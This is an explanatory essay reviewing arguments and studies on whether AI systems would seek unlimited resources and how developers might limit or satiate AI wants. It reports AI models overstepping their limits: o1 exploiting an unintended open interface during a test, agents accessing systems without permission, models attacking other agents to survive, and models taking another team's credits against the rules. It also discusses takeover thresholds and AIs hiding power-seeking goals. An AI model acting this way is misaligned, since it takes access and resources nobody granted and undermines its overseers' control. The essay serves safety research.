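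Yudkowsky also argues that one unbounded part of a goal is enough to make an AI keep wanting more resources. He expects training to produce utility functions with perhaps a hundred parts, and thinks a part that covers the whole world is simpler than one with limits on space, time and effort. So at least one part could probably always gain a little from more energy. Suppose an AI has 99 wants that it can fully satisfy, worth 1 point each, and one that adds a millionth of a point per terawatt. At 20 terawatts, the last want is worth 0.00002 points. With the Sun's whole output, it is worth 385 million, so the AI would give up satisfying the other 99 to get that energy.

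This argument is harder to answer because it requires only one failure. But the calculation assumes that the value of the last want rises linearly with energy. If it rose with the logarithm of energy instead, at a millionth of a point per unit of the natural logarithm, moving from 20 TW to the Sun's output would add only about 0.00003 points, and a modest concern for people would easily outweigh that. A want that covers the whole world also need not favour using more energy, since Gallow's randomly chosen desires are as likely to count against taking something as for it. Yudkowsky's claim about which functions are simpler is a conjecture about training, and nobody has tested it on a system nearly as powerful as those he has in mind.

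Yudkowsky argues that contented people are weak evidence that intelligent minds can have limited wants. Nobody has ever offered these people the universe, he says, so we can infer little from their lack of ambition about what they would do with it.

Yudkowsky's remaining reason is that developers would replace an AI that wanted little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a 1-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers want AIs that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, it had to find secret text by breaking into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with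 a command that printed the text.

The example is good evidence that training can produce persistence, and that a persistent model may use access that nobody meant to give it. It is weaker evidence that an AI would have unlimited wants, because the task had a clear end and OpenAI's account of the run stops there. Someone can work on a proof for years without wanting a planet's worth of computers. Customers also pay for the computing their AIs use, so developers have a reason to make models that stay within a budget. But Yudkowsky's argument does not require every AI to be insatiable. If one company settled for an AI with limited wants, another could build a more ambitious one. Limited wants in most AIs would then protect people only if those AIs, or the people using them, could restrain the more ambitious one.

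### Giving AIs what takes little to give

Even if developers cannot choose what an AI wants, they may be able to satisfy some of its unintended wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* presents this idea and compares such wants to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat.

An AI's limited want is most likely to be a wish for high scores. Developers could satisfy it by giving the AI a high score in a calculation that never affects the model they deploy. Such a wish can lead to trouble if it isn't satisfied. In July 2026, AI agents accessed computer systems without permission, and the evaluation organisation METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how they were scored.

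Developers would first have to find out how much is enough for the AI. They could offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, and adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. They would then give it that payment for every task, as long as they did not catch it undermining their control. They could add a small bonus for good work.

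If the AI has no other unintended wants, it should attempt a takeover only if

chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that developers will keep paying.

An AI that fully trusts the developers to keep giving it what they promised would need a 99% chance of success before trying to take humans' resources. If it is only 80% sure they will, a 79% chance is enough. Developers therefore have a reason to keep even small promises to their AIs.

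The proposal's author tried a version of the offer on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The model could choose either a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, or a 90% chance of getting what it wanted most. It reluctantly chose the donation in one trial and refused to choose in the other. It generally denied having preferences of this kind. It may have had none, or it may have treated them as something to be ashamed of, so the trials do not establish what it wanted.

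Redwood Research considers finding out what an AI wants to be the biggest obstacle, and describes several other limits:

- An AI may hide more ambitious goals. If 90% of its unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the 90% leaves it free to pursue power.
- It may work less hard once it is satisfied. Training it to work harder could make it harder to satisfy.
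- It may overestimate its chance of a successful takeover.
- An AI vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

The method is therefore meant for AIs that cannot yet easily overpower people. An AI-run industry would also have the least energy to spare during that period, so a delay could be valuable. But the delay would protect people in the longer run only if people used it to build AIs with better goals.

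### A goal of being switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI the main goal of being switched off, which is an unusual kind of limited goal. An AI that is off uses no energy. Earlier papers by Jarryd Martin and colleagues and by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson also discussed the idea.

The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is weak enough that any AI with a dangerous ability can get out and reach a button that switches it off. For example, developers worried about unrestricted internet access could set up a website that switches the AI off when it visits. If the AI ever gained that access, it would visit the site. An AI that cannot reach the button turns to its second aim, which is to be useful to people.

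This goal can also lead to unlimited consumption if the AI's makers define it badly. If the AI kept running after it pressed the button, it might gather resources to make sure it had pressed it, or to press it again and again. The button therefore has to switch the AI off. But if the goal is only to be off, the AI might achieve it by blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal of switching itself off by pressing the button, combined with a penalty for other changes to the world.

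Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous AI under four assumptions:

1. Every dangerous ability requires more skill than reaching the button does.
2. Developers test an AI of intermediate skill before they build a dangerous one.
3. The AI they test presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger AIs.

Suppose an AI's skill were a single number, and that it could reach the button at 7 and became dangerous at 10. Developers who moved from 6 to 8 would see the AI switch itself off, but developers who jumped from 6 to 11 would have no warning.

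Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and warns against treating the method as permission to proceed without caution. Developers might react to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until they had a dangerous AI that could not reach the button. Training might also give the AI a different goal from the one they intended. And people might come to depend on an AI for their survival before it found a way, years later, to switch itself off. If it ran the farms by then, pursuing this limited goal could cause a famine even if the AI took no one's resources.

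### Whether language models keep to a limit

Most of these proposals are about AIs far more capable than today's, but researchers have used small simulations to test whether language models respect limits. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave four tasks to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run, and saw its past actions and scores at every step.

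Both models mostly succeeded when they had to keep a single quantity near its target while it drifted at random. With two quantities, each with its own target, both models sometimes pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the second quantity close to its target of 100 for a few steps, then added more and more. By the end it was adding up to 325 at a time, and the quantity was about 11,000 too high. On one late step, it gained 325 points for consuming and lost about 110,000 for overshooting.

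In another task, the models could add up to ten units a step, split between two totals. The reward grew with the logarithm of each total, so returns diminished, and there was a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 on and finished with 1,076 units there and 154 in the second, where an extra unit would have been worth about seven times as much. A hint about balance improved the results but did not prevent all such failures.

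In the last task, the models harvested a resource that regrew faster when more of it remained. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini was still averaging about 3 units a step at the end, although the regrowth formula would have allowed more than 5.

In the runaway cases, the models appeared to be maximising, but this made their scores much worse, so they were not competently maximising those scores. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions. The study shows that a model can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then ignore it, but it reports typical failures instead of overall failure rates, so it does not establish how common the problem is.

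### How models behave when resources run short

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models as agents in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of a society that gathers food. The agents moved around, used energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could share energy or kill other agents to take theirs. Their instructions explained these rules but did not tell them to survive.

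When two agents had little energy and no more was available, GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model, so the percentages are rough estimates.

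The researchers also told the agents to fetch treasure. Every GPT-4o agent did so when the path was safe, but only a third did when it led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always kept going. When energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct that models learn from human writing. A simpler explanation, which also fits the effect of a single sentence about a game, is that the models were continuing the kind of story the instructions suggested. Either way, the models differed too much to support a general claim that AIs want ever more resources.

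Groups of models can use up a shared resource without any of them aiming to. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups failed to preserve the resource, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. More capable models might avoid that kind of failure.

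*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery propose and vote on their own laws. This helped the whole group survive when fish were plentiful, but not when there were too few to feed everyone. The agents proposed laws that would have removed some members to save the rest, but voted those laws down. In *The Energy Society* (2026), where agents stopped running once they used up their allowance of text, smaller models coped unexpectedly well with scarcity. When the agents competed, they sometimes gave one another self-serving advice.

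### Whether models take what a task needs

InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 tasks used to detect reasoning about goals such as avoiding shutdown, hacking computers or making copies of oneself. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used it to see whether training for persistence makes such reasoning more common. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, at 16 stages of its training. In the final phase, the model practised problems in areas such as mathematics and coding and got a reward for answers that a program could check.

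The share of answers with such reasoning was 25% after the model learned from example answers. It rose to 46% early in the final phase, then fell to 12% by the end. In this model, then, rewarding success did not steadily increase this behaviour. But another AI judged the answers, and a second judge agreed with it only 69% of the time on average and 55% at the peak. The tasks also measure what a model writes, which depends heavily on the wording of the request. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), changing a short instruction at the end of the prompt moved one model's rate from about 82% to under 3%.

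Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured models' actions instead. In *Instrumental Choices*, they gave ten models seven realistic office tasks on a computer, each with an approved method and a useful shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a team was about to run out of money for cloud computing, and the model could take credits from another team without approval. In another, it could use someone else's account to get computing time sooner.

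The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Whether the approved method worked had the largest effect. Models took the prohibited shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the method worked, and in 37 when the researchers blocked it. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it less often if it was useless than if it was useful.

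In the budget task, when the approved method was blocked, a model called GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the rules cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

This is better evidence than the survival games, because the tasks resemble real work and the researchers checked what the models had done to the files and accounts. It supports the idea that models sometimes take resources because a task requires them. However, the tasks were short and nobody else was using the systems. The researchers also did not test whether a model would keep taking credits after it covered the shortfall, which would distinguish a limited want from an unlimited one.
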